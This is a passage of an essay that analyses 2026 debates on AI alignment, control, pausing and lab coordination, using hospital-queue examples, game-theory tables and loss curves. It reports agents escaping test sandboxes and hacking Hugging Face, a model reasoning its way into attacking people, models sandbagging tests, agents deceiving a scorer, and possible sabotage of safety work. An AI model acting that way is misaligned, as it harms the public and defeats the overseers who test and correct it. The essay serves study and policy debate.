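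This is why some critics say that alignment in practice means satisfying customers. Even some people who value the work partly agree. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor write that alignment has reduced harmful and biased outputs but has also been "instrumental" in selling language models. Scores on benchmarks of user preference mostly rise with capability, and high scores don't show whether a model serves anyone other than its users.

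Pleasing customers can still protect the public when harm is easy to trace. Narayanan and Kapoor compare self-driving cars with social media. Waymo had the best safety record of four self-driving companies and became the market leader, while Cruise lost its licence and fell behind. They think safety was part of the reason, because people can usually tell when a vehicle has caused a crash, and the company's reputation suffers at once. Social media companies have faced much less pressure because it is very hard to show that a recommendation algorithm caused a particular harm. The hospital's agent is probably more like social media. If a patient dies after four months in the queue, it may be impossible to tell whether a different order would have saved her.

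A related criticism is that models learn to satisfy their evaluators. *Alignment Backfire* (2026) examines safety interventions on groups of AI agents in 16 languages and reports that their effect can reverse depending on the language. It compares alignment to a treatment programme for offenders that produces people whose documented behaviour meets the institution's own criteria for having been treated, whether or not they have otherwise changed. If developers set those criteria mainly with English speakers in mind, speakers of other languages could get a worse model that passes the same tests. The comparison goes too far as a description of all alignment training, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 still behaved better than its predecessor when Anthropic suppressed the model's recognition of tests.

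The letter's request for "loyal" systems also drew a moral objection. In a LessWrong post that received about twenty downvotes in a few hours, by kornai's count, kornai rejected the word as an example of the "AI-as-slave" paradigm. *Safety without alignment* (2023), the source of that phrase, calls the paradigm unethical and argues that safety should rest on mechanisms that get stronger as an agent develops, above all its ability to reason logically. *Defining and Explorting the Intelligence Space* (2023) defines a slave as an intentional subordinate that is property, and warns that too much focus on alignment could put AI systems in that position. It favors making them "responsible members of society".

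The moral part of this objection holds only if AI systems have interests that servitude could harm, and the definition doesn't show that they do. The practical part applies whether or not they have such interests. An agent that was simply loyal to the manager would falsify the arrival dates of referrals if the manager asked, so it could behave no better than the manager.

It is doubtful that reasoning would do better. Logic can show an agent that two of its aims conflict, but it can't supply decent aims. Claude Mythos 5 reasoned its way into attacking real people. Its arguments were invalid, and a better logician might have rejected them. But people also need to be able to correct an agent whose logic is valid and whose premises are wrong, and an agent that trusts its own conclusions above theirs may not let them.

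Another answer is to ask the public. That is harder than it sounds, because a group can lack a consistent preference even if each of its members has one. Suppose the hospital consults three groups of equal size about whom to see first:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | The sickest | Those treatment would help most | Those who have waited longest |
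| Patients | Those who have waited longest | The sickest | Those treatment would help most |
| Managers | Those treatment would help most | Those who have waited longest | The sickest |

Two of the three groups would rather treat the sickest patients first than those whom treatment would help most. Two of the three also prefer treating those it would help most to treating those who have waited longest, and two of the three prefer treating those who have waited longest to treating the sickest. Every rule loses to another, so the result depends on the voting method, which someone has to choose.

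Voting also disadvantages the patients whose doctors write poor English. They are a tenth of the urgent cases and would lose any vote in which their interests differed from everyone else's. Gebru and colleagues argue that the people most affected should have a say, which is a stronger demand than a vote. The O'Reilly essay similarly argues that nobody will build unbiased systems unless women and minorities help design them.

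Narayanan and Kapoor propose value pluralism as a rule for governments, not for training models. They say policymakers should prefer measures that people with very different values can accept, and avoid restrictions on freedom that some could reasonably reject. At the hospital, this would mean looking for rules that all three groups can accept before trying to rank their preferences. The groups could probably agree that the agent must never falsify a record, that the hospital must publish how it orders the queue, and that patients can appeal. The hospital would still have to choose an order, but patients could see and challenge that choice.

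### Whether to make models safe or the places that use them

Narayanan and Kapoor argue more broadly that no property of a model can by itself make it safe, because whether an ability is harmful depends on the context. They call AI a normal technology, meaning that people can keep control of it by the methods that have worked for other powerful technologies. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) explains that the term doesn't mean AI is mundane or predictable.

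Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an employee a message that seems to come from someone trustworthy. An attacker might use AI to read public profiles, pick a target and write a persuasive email. None of these tasks is malicious in itself, and a model that writes the email lacks the information to distinguish marketing from fraud. If developers make the model refuse, honest users lose a useful tool. Giving it enough personal information about users to judge their intentions would create new data to steal. So the best defences are email filters, safer browsers and staff training. They make a similar argument about biological weapons, where the main safeguard would be screening orders for the materials.

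Narayanan and Kapoor apply this to misalignment too. They expect most systems that take instructions dangerously literally to fail early, because organisations normally trust a system with important decisions only after it has done well at less important ones. If a robot sent to get paperclips as quickly as possible tried to steal them, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone gave it control of a factory. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk because further research could still show that the true risk is zero.

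This leads them to favour resilience, a system's capacity to deal with harm, over trying to perfect models. A resilient hospital would give its agent access only to the records it needs, make every change reversible and keep a manual queue ready. These measures limit the damage from a hidden instruction, a misjudged blood test or an agent with the wrong aim, and the hospital doesn't have to know in advance which it will face.

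The journalist Derek Thompson challenged this view in 2026. He credits Narayanan and Kapoor with pointing out that bubbles, monopolies and an early period of safety chaos are all normal for a new technology. But he thinks AI is abnormal in one respect, because its new abilities can surprise even its developers. By Narayanan and Kapoor's account, he concludes that this could justify extraordinary measures, such as stopping companies from selling products the government considers too dangerous.

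Narayanan and Kapoor had argued that AI will change the economy slowly because organisations take a long time to adopt it. In their answer, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), they concede that attackers don't have to wait for that adoption. They still prefer resilience because rivals can match the best models within months, and an AI model, unlike a nuclear weapon, doesn't depend on a rare material that governments can control. They compare language models to earlier programs that found software flaws far faster than any human. Attackers could freely get those programs, but so could defenders, who knew their own systems better.

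They admit that governments have given resilience little help. It needs many agencies, companies and local bodies to act together, and they consider the US federal government bad at this. Hospitals, schools and power grids are among the institutions they list as poorly defended.

### How the incidents of 2026 tested this view

The attack on Hugging Face poses a problem for the argument that systems have to earn trust gradually, because the agents escaped during testing, when nobody had given them any important responsibility. Nolan (2026) reports in *The runaway OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face also breached a customer* that their activity lasted about a week and reached a customer of a second technology company.

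Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, accept that they paid too little attention to risks that arise while a company is still developing and evaluating a model, and that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They also say they underestimated how fast AI could improve in particular fields such as hacking.

They think extra money would achieve more if it went to control, meaning security measures designed for AI agents, than to alignment. This work includes research on controlling more capable agents, turning existing research into usable tools, and changing how companies are run so that people use those tools. They believe known control methods would have stopped the attack, and they want companies to be liable for what their agents do. They disagree with security specialists who see nothing new in the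 problem, because methods that work on today's agents may fail on more capable ones.

Kapoor and Narayanan also count the incidents as evidence for their prediction that dangerous behaviour will become visible while it is still fairly harmless. The agents were bad at hiding what they had done, and the public reaction was fierce even though the damage was small.

The obvious reply is that autonomous agents may soon do serious harm before any institution reacts, because agents work in hours while a law or a new security standard takes years. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. This partly supports both sides. The danger became visible early, as Kapoor and Narayanan would expect, and there was time to respond. But OpenAI, which had built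 the agents and was the institution best placed to respond, failed to do so.

Their prediction also depends on agents remaining bad at hiding what they do. In tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, a recent model told to escape a weak sandbox often did so without raising an alarm, so the next failure may be harder to see. If it is, control and alignment become hard to rank, because a monitor that misses many escapes is much less worrying when the model rarely tries to escape.

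*AI is not normal technology*, an essay on LessWrong, grants that safety-critical organisations adopt AI slowly but argues that Narayanan and Kapoor understate its effects. The events of 2026 strengthen that criticism for hacking, because an agent can hack without an organisation adopting it. They are weaker evidence about medicine or banking, where an agent can do little until someone gives it access.

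### LeCun's case for building better systems

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, is much less worried than either. Forlini (2026) reports in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* that he has "zero concerns" about the incidents. He calls them "totally preventable" and blames leaky sandboxes and poor oversight. He says the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do".

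He set out the rest of his position in Seoul on 12 October 2026. The Korean news site iNews24 reports that he compared AI to jet aircraft and said AI would be safer to develop than jets, given suitable safety standards. He expects progress to come gradually in many separate fields, so he thinks no AI system could suddenly become powerful enough to rule humanity. He also thinks that, outside mathematics and software, today's models mostly repeat human knowledge. The Chinese financial site JRJ adds that he expects the next advance to come from world models, systems that predict how their surroundings will change if they take a particular action. He thinks better architecture and safety engineering can control the risks of greater autonomy.

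On this view, safety is part of building a good machine, just as avoiding crashes is part of designing aircraft, so a separate list of safety goals makes little sense. One plausible mechanism is that an agent that could predict the results of its actions could rule out a harmful plan before starting it, whereas a developer who trains away bad behaviour has to wait until it appears.

LeCun is right that better engineering would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, and Kapoor and Narayanan agree. His account of the agents is less accurate, since METR found that many of them knew they were exceeding their task and at least one declined to join. Better prediction wouldn't settle what an agent should aim for. If the hospital's agent could foresee exactly how pleased the manager would be with falsified dates, it might falsify them more skilfully. The comparison with jets is also weak in one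 respect, because an engine behaves the same way whether or not an inspector is watching, and developers can't yet assume this about their models.

LeCun has a stake in the outcome because his new company, AMI Labs, works on the kind of system he recommends. The heads of companies that warn about their own products have a stake too. Researchers can test his claim by checking whether world models are easier to control once they are as capable as today's language models.

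*The AIs Are Not Going Rogue* (Archer and Suhendra, 2026), by a philosopher at Microsoft and a computer science student at Oxford, gives a different reason to think the agents weren't rebelling. Archer and Suhendra argue that a truly general intelligence would reconsider its plan when events showed it to be absurd, whereas language models only extend a story that has already begun. On this view, an agent that breaks into a company to improve its score has reached the limits of its intelligence. They are less hopeful than LeCun because they think that giving a model a body or letting it learn from results wouldn't by itself change this. The agent that declined to join the attack is some evidence against them, since it did question the plan. Even if they are right, an agent too limited to question its orders can still do a lot of damage.

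### What evidence could settle

Many of these disagreements are about facts, and research could narrow them. Others would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts.

| Disagreement | Mainly about | What could help to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Does concern about future AI take attention from present harms? | Facts | Tracking how funders and lawmakers change their priorities |
| Will dangerous agents keep failing visibly before they do serious harm? | Facts | Full incident reports, and tests of how well agents hide |
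| Will better-designed systems be easier to control? | Facts | Building world models and testing them |
| Whose wishes should an AI system serve when they conflict? | Values | Fair procedures for deciding, but no experiment |
| May a government restrict developers because of a disputed forecast? | Values | Public argument about freedom and risk |

The two kinds of disagreement are often mixed together. Suppose a funder can pay either for audits of biased hospital agents, which would save 50 lives, or for research that slightly lowers the chance of human extinction. If the research lowers that chance by one in a million, it saves on average 8,000 of the eight billion people alive today and is the better choice. If it lowers the chance by only one in a billion, it saves eight, and the audits are better. People who disagree about the size of the reduction disagree about facts. But someone who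 also counts a trillion people who might live in the future would choose the research even at one in a billion, because it would save about a thousand lives on average. Measuring AI systems could not settle whether to count those future people.

Narayanan and Kapoor distrust such calculations altogether, because estimates of the chance of catastrophe aren't based on any record of similar events and vary from one forecaster to the next, often by factors of ten or more. They prefer policies that would help no matter who turns out to be right, such as protecting whistleblowers, building early warning systems and requiring companies to be transparent, which Gebru and colleagues also want.

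Narayanan and Kapoor support releasing powerful models openly, which spreads power more widely and gives defenders better tools. They acknowledge that the same policy could make a superintelligent system harder to control, if anyone ever builds one.

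## Whether capability work should wait for safety work

The 2023 letter asked for a six-month pause. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at almost every kind of thinking. The signatories, who included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, wanted the ban to last until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence can be safe and controllable, and until the public strongly supports building it. By late 2026 the chief executive of Anthropic and the chief scientist of OpenAI were also calling for slower progress, though neither wanted a ban.

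### Positions between a ban and a race

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue for an international agreement to halt capability work everywhere. In their view, developers who use anything like present methods can't choose what a superintelligence will want, and nobody will get a second attempt if the first one goes wrong. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes Soares' comparison with a bridge. Some experts put the chance that AI destroys civilisation at 2% to 20% and others at more than 90%. Soares says that if engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, somebody would close it immediately. This is a good reason to put the burden of proof on developers, but the comparison is limited because no single authority can close every AI laboratory in the world.

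The AI Futures Project, a non-profit whose earlier scenario *AI 2027* reached the US vice president, thinks people can delay superintelligence but not prevent it. Its July 2026 plan, which Axios' *First look* describes, would delay superintelligence until 2040 through a "verified slowdown" between the United States and China. Companies in several countries would advance slowly and in the open, so that a change that might otherwise take a year would take about a decade. The best argument for this is that more time would help with problems alignment research can't solve, such as mass unemployment or the concentration of power. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the plan's six authors, accepts that governments probably won't listen, but thinks it is still worth recommending what would be good.

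Employees of the leading laboratories made a more limited request that month in a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing automated AI research. akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, counted 1,134 signatories on the first day, 267 of them anonymous, and the total passed 1,300 in August. Amodei and Pachocki both signed. The signatories didn't ask any company to slow down now, as Nolan (2026) points out in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. People who disagree about whether a slowdown is necessary can therefore agree to prepare for one. Preparing early matters because treaties and inspection methods take too long to develop once an emergency has started.

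Soares thought the statement was too soft. He objected that its phrase about realising AI's potential makes a dangerous technology sound like a good thing that needs a little extra care, and that security measures will be useless once AI systems improve themselves in earnest. Mowshowitz, who supports the statement, replied that vaguer wording won more signatures. By one count he quotes, about 10% of Anthropic's employees had signed by the first evening, compared with 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google DeepMind. These shares don't show how many would have agreed, because the organisers seem to have focused on senior staff. In September, the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws asked for more than preparation. Their letter on the New York State Assembly's website (2026) called on all the frontier laboratories to immediately set up a mutually agreed framework for pacing.

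Anthropic argues that a careful company should stay at the frontier, partly because safety researchers need to study the strongest models. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, adds that a leading company can influence its rivals. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and he finds that those companies soon take an interest in it. He admits that this works better for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

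Amodei has changed his mind about slowing AI development. *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)* (Puel, 2026) reports that in January 2026 he argued it was basically impossible, because autocracies would carry on if democracies held back. In September he called for slower progress because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar group of agents could take over the whole internet. By November he still considered pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", but wanted legal speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

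The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, rejects even this. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," he said in September, according to Axios's *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. He added that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead in AI. Others see less need for a pause because they doubt the danger. LeCun says he has no concerns about extinction, and Narayanan and Kapoor would rather strengthen society's defences than restrict development on the basis of disputed forecasts.

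### How fast AI is improving

The case for slowing down depends partly on how quickly dangerous abilities will arrive. Many benchmarks no longer distinguish the best models, so in November 2026 OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss. This loss is the average of −log(p) over the tokens in a text the model hasn't seen, where p is the probability the model gave to each token. It is zero for perfect predictions and larger for worse ones.

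In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluator METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) examined 13 OpenAI models tested on the company's own code. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until about February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Perplexity, the exponential of the loss, is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is in effect choosing between. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, perplexity fell by about 2% a year before the change and about 14% a year after it.

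This doesn't mean that AI is becoming useful or dangerous seven times as fast. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o and o3, two OpenAI models with about the same pretraining loss. GPT-4o scored 127 and o3 scored 149 on the capability index that combines many benchmarks, a larger gap than the one between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Much of o3's lead came from reinforcement learning, which takes place after pretraining.

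The speed-up may also be temporary. *gw's Shortform* (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problem in early 2026, and could then apply two years of ordinary research at once, using chips it already had. If so, the loss should soon fall more slowly again. gw treats this as the default explanation but doesn't claim it is certain. A few more models in 2027 would help settle the question.

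*nostalgebraist's Shortform* notes that OpenAI's scores on the capability index began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and that Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Anthropic's speedup may therefore come from the same advance, made later, rather than from AI that speeds up research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined the question with unusual access to the company, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative. They reported that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

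The evidence that progress has sped up is therefore stronger than the evidence that AI caused it. The cause matters because a late breakthrough gives developers one burst of progress, whereas AI that improves AI could keep accelerating it.

Pachocki thinks the second outcome is likely if development continues on its present path. He strongly expects that OpenAI could sustain its present speed until AI systems do the research that produces their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. These are informed judgements, and nobody can calculate such a probability from loss curves.

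### Whether a pause only delays the problem

A pause helps only if safety research gains more from it than capability research does. Take the earlier example in which dangerous capability is 10 years away and adequate safety is 12. Suppose governments stop capability work for P years. Safety researchers continue, but at a fraction f of their usual speed because they have no new models to study. After the pause, developers make up a fraction g of the time they lost, because they have spent it collecting chips and ideas. The waiting times become

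capability: 10 + P(1 − g) years

safety: 12 + P(1 − f) years

Safety comes first only if P is greater than 2 / (f − g).

| Speed of safety research during the pause (f) | Lost time that developers make up (g) | Pause needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | More than 2 years |
| 50% | 0% | More than 4 years |
| 80% | 30% | More than 4 years |
| 50% | 50% | No pause is long enough |

People who say a pause only delays the problem are in effect assuming the case in the last row, while people who think six months would make a large difference are assuming that safety work is already nearly on time.

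Amodei's change of mind fits this calculation well. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that a pause made little sense in 2023 because researchers would have had nothing useful to do with it. Models couldn't yet act coherently as agents or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying their alignment was like studying human psychology in bacteria. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine" for alignment research. In other words, f was low in 2023 and is high now. He thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

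This also weakens the argument that safety researchers need to keep building stronger models. They need access to strong models, but if they still have so much to learn from the existing ones, the next one can wait. Much research doesn't need the strongest models. Experiments with small models have shown how training can teach a model to evade a probe and how a reward model's errors grow into bad behaviour. But researchers could hardly have learned from a small model that GPT-6 Astra controls its written reasoning so much better than its predecessors, or that hundreds of agents would cooperate to deceive a scorer. Some faults may first appear in models that nobody has built yet, and a long pause would leave those faults undiscovered.

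What a pause covers determines how much lost time developers can make up. A ban on large training runs still lets them develop better methods, which they could use as soon as it ended. A slowdown may avoid part of this problem, because safety researchers keep getting new models to study. It also gives developers less reason to stockpile chips for a single enormous run.

Even a delay that makes AI safer would postpone its benefits. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could prevent a tenth of those deaths, a year's delay would result in six million deaths that could have been prevented. If the delay lowered the chance of human extinction by one percentage point, it would save an expected 80 million of the people alive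 today. With these figures, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers that chance by more than about 0.08 percentage points. Someone who thinks the danger is close to zero will see mostly the harm from waiting.

### Whether defenders need stronger AI

Pachocki considers defence the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly. He expects AI agents to be able to break into all but the most secure computer systems. He thinks defenders will need powerful, aligned AI to secure those systems, to stop rogue agents as they act and to invent new kinds of protection. He warns that this argument must not become an excuse for recklessness.

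Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, calls the argument circular because it answers the dangers of powerful AI with more powerful AI. That criticism is fair for developers as a group, because if they all slowed down, attackers would have weaker models and defenders would need less capability. But a single company can't achieve this by slowing down alone. If a reckless rival will have a dangerous hacking ability in six months, defenders are better off having it now. The argument therefore supports keeping level with the most dangerous rival, and it gets weaker with every rival that joins a slowdown.

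Defenders also need time to fix the flaws that AI models find. In April 2026 Anthropic said that its Claude Mythos model had found flaws in widely used software that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. A company that learns of such a flaw has to write a fix, test it and persuade its customers to install it. If a much stronger model comes out every few months, attackers may find new flaws before defenders have fixed the old ones. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that the world may have to pace AI development so that society can "harden" against new abilities. Pachocki thinks there is now a narrow window for securing critical systems with the best models available, work that doesn't have to wait for a better model.

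### Two laboratories and two games

Many people in the industry would like everyone to slow down but don't want to do so alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* compares their position to the prisoner's dilemma from game theory. Suppose two laboratories, A and B, each choose either to race or to pace their work so that safety can keep up. Each cell below shows how good the result is for A, then for B.

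| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B paces, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by pacing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by pacing. So A does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both therefore race and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had paced. A promise to pace doesn't help, because each still gains by breaking it.

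Now suppose that racing alone is so dangerous that the winner gets only 2. A laboratory that wins the market may still lose control of its system.

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B paces, A now does better by pacing too, so neither laboratory wants to break an agreement that both are keeping. But if A expects B to race, A still races. Let p be the probability A assigns to B pacing. Pacing gives A an average of 3p and racing gives it 2p + (1 − p), so A should pace if p is more than one half.

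Each laboratory therefore has to believe that the danger is real and that the other believes it too. Public statements such as "Pacing the Frontier" can help, since each laboratory can read what its rivals' leaders say they believe. They are weak evidence, though, because a laboratory that intends to race would also want its rival to pace itself.

Pachocki's account of OpenAI resembles the first game. He writes that the company directs its research towards recursive self-improvement because it believes this is the only way to stay at the frontier. He adds that he isn't implying that researchers collectively would be right to greatly accelerate this research, especially in the short term.

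If Bessent is right that falling behind China would be a disaster, pacing alone might be worth −6 instead of 0. In the second game, A should then pace only if it is at least 87.5% sure that B will. A Chinese laboratory outside the agreement might also overtake two American ones that pace together. If that possibility cuts the value of pacing together from 3 to below 2, both American laboratories go back to racing. So a deal among American companies could fail even if they trusted one another completely, unless it left them a comfortable lead or China joined.

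Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, discusses a related argument from the RAND research institute that a rival whose dangerous project nobody can stop has no reason to fear others and can press ahead while they hold back. Clark compares current US strategy to spending everything on a car's engine and nothing on its brakes.

### Whether rivals could check that each other had slowed down

Inspection can make keeping the agreement worthwhile even in the first game. Suppose a laboratory that races in secret gets caught with probability q, early enough for the other to start racing as well. Cheating then yields 1 with probability q and 4 otherwise, an average of 4 − 3q. If q is more than one third, that is less than the 3 it would get by keeping the agreement. Imperfect inspection is therefore enough, even without fines, as long as the other laboratory can catch up once it finds out. If a secret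 lead can become permanent within weeks, inspectors have to do much better.

The laboratories also have to agree on what to measure. Pachocki has proposed shared limits based partly on pretraining loss. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Loss reflects better methods as well as more chips, so a company couldn't evade the limit by training more efficiently. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's loss curve in return, but warned of several drawbacks. Pretraining loss doesn't measure gains from reinforcement learning, so a company could obey the limit and still go from a GPT-4o to an o3. Companies would then have a reason to rely more on reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn to cheat. They could also use the wait to find better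 training methods.

An older proposal, *Coordinated Pausing*, would have developers test each model for dangerous abilities and all pause if any model failed. It cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% thought that laboratories should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. The scheme would not interrupt development until a test gave cause for concern. However, it depends on the tests, and models now often recognise tests and can deliberately do badly on them.

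Amodei also wants each company to give outside evaluators the same access its employees have, which Anthropic has begun to do voluntarily. He compares these evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that bank supervisors have power only because governments require them and can impose heavy fines. He argues that evaluators who sit beside Anthropic's staff and do similar work for a fraction of the pay will eventually apply for jobs there. If they were paid similar salaries, the money would have to come from people who have invested in the company.

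METR's assessment of Anthropic gives both men some support. The evaluators saw evidence that no outsider had seen, and they could publish their main conclusions about risk and disclose that Anthropic had removed material. But Anthropic chose what to remove. It said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers, which is reasonable for a company that wants the field to slow down but also helps it compete with them.

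Inspection across borders would be harder. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* argues that if the risks are as large as Amodei says, an agreement among democracies isn't enough. It recommends a United Nations process that draws on decades of arms control, in which rivals who distrusted each other found ways to check compliance. Inspectors can count missiles more easily than they can tell whether a data centre is training a model or serving customers. The AI Futures Project therefore proposes that companies disclose everything except their models' weights, so that outsiders can check their work. Companies would lose many trade secrets, some of which a government might regard as military secrets.

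Competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products, so even willing companies face legal trouble. Amodei says some kinds of coordination will therefore need government support. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that OpenAI had already argued in June 2026 that democratic governments should set the rules, rather than private companies acting alone.

### AI systems that do alignment research

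Some developers hope to avoid choosing between safety and speed by having AI do the safety research. If a company could run thousands of AI systems that do competent alignment research, safety research might catch up without a pause in capability work. Pachocki adds that nobody has a satisfactory theory of how models generalise from their training, and that people are unlikely to find one soon without help from more powerful AI.

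In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* describes this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. By March 2028 OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher that would choose its own questions and need less supervision.

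Kahn reports that, by OpenAI's measurements, its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday by mid-August. Each researcher was running more experiments than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025, and several teams had stopped holding sessions to solve colleagues' technical problems because agents now dealt with most of those problems. The median researcher spent a little over $600 a day on agents, while the top tenth of spenders spent $7,000 or more.

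The figure of 3.1 measures effort, so it doesn't show that research goes four times as fast. People still set the priorities, judge the results and decide which systems to train and release. When agents spent four to eight hours on a task and succeeded, a person had stepped in at least once in most cases. High-level research planning was a tiny part of the work researchers handed over.

Checking could become the main limit. If a person needs an hour to check each agent-workday, checking 3.1 agent-workdays takes a little over three hours, and checking ten takes longer than an eight-hour day. The company then has to check only a sample or let other AI systems check the work, which brings back the problem of models that learn to satisfy a grader.

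Critics expect capabilities to improve first because they are easier to measure. An agent can check within hours whether it has lowered pretraining loss, but a method it proposes for making models honest may do very well on every available test and still not work. Pachocki himself notes that current methods generally improve easily measured abilities faster than others.

As a rough example, suppose agents make coding and experiments ten times as fast but can't speed up human judgement. If judgement takes up 10% of a capability project, the project goes about 5.3 times as fast (1 / (0.1 + 0.09)). If it takes up half of an alignment project, that project goes only 1.8 times as fast. Dangerous capability that was 10 years away would then arrive in 1.9 years, and safety that was 12 years away would take 6.6. Safety would arrive nearly five years after dangerous capability instead of two.

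The shares are invented, and extra agents might help alignment more if a shortage of chips is holding back capability research. Agents can't speed up training runs, and capability research usually needs more computing than safety research. Some alignment work is also easy to score, such as reducing how often a model breaks out of a sandbox. Agents will still probably help capability research more, but companies can influence this by deciding which projects get them.

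The automated researchers may also be untrustworthy. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) warns that AI agents might sabotage safety work or set up unauthorised copies of themselves inside a company. Anthropic has already seen such sabotage on a small scale, in the model it deliberately exposed to ways of cheating. An agent with that tendency would do the most harm as a researcher, which is the job its developers most want to give it. OpenAI admits that it does not yet know how to reach aligned, full recursive self-improvement safely.

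AI assistance strengthens the case for a short delay. One commenter quoted by Mowshowitz used to think slowing down was pointless, but changed his mind after seeing how much agents had sped up the best alignment researchers he knew. Six extra months with such agents could be worth several years of work at the speed of 2023, but only if companies used the agents for alignment during those months and not mainly to build the next model.

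### What companies say and what they do

Companies that call for a slowdown are among those with the most to gain from racing. About 40% of the US stock market now depends on expectations about AI, according to Axios.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| What its leaders want | Pachocki hopes for voluntary slowdowns until shared safety standards exist, and wants those standards to be mandatory | Amodei wants slower progress and a law with speed limits |
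| What it has done | Paused some training after the attack on Hugging Face | Gave outside evaluators continuing access |
| What points the other way | Released GPT-6 Astra, which it rates as a "critical" cybersecurity risk | Planned for a valuation above $2 trillion while warning investors of existential risk |

OpenAI's record is harder to interpret. Its policy commits it to pause development at the "critical" level of risk until it has better controls. Nolan reports that several outside experts thought the attack on Hugging Face might already have reached that level, but OpenAI didn't confirm this at the time. In September it rated Astra "critical" and began to release it. The company had added security restrictions, so it could argue that it had met the policy's condition, but OpenAI both set that condition and decided that it had met it.

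OpenAI's lobbying has also differed from the views in its chief scientist's essay. Pachocki wants third-party auditors, governments or international bodies to enforce safety standards. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, pointed out that OpenAI had tried to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts. Dean Ball, who works on long-term strategy at OpenAI, told Axios that the company was preparing safeguards that governments don't yet require, such as a formal policy for reporting serious incidents.

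Anthropic has taken at least one unilateral step in line with its statements, though Puel describes its early measures as modest. Karpf believes Amodei is sincere but argues that his proposals all happen to favour Anthropic, since they would make rivals adopt practices it already has. He also notes that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay selling shares to the public. Altman, by contrast, said OpenAI would delay its share sale until it could make confident decisions about safety, although the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the time.

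Insiders have also criticized the companies. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September, said that neither company was acting responsibly. Hubinger agreed with much of what Coxon had written about the danger. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but said it did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

A company's mixed motives don't make its warnings false. In the first game, a laboratory that sincerely wants everyone to slow down still races until something forces its rivals to slow down too. Competition is a weaker excuse for opposing audits, because a rule that applied to every laboratory would remove the reason to race.

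The United States had no such rule at the end of 2026. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the White House accord that six AI and chip companies signed in September. The accord calls for outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members. President Trump called it "morally binding", and David Sacks, his AI adviser, said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. Amodei, who also signed it, called it only a start.
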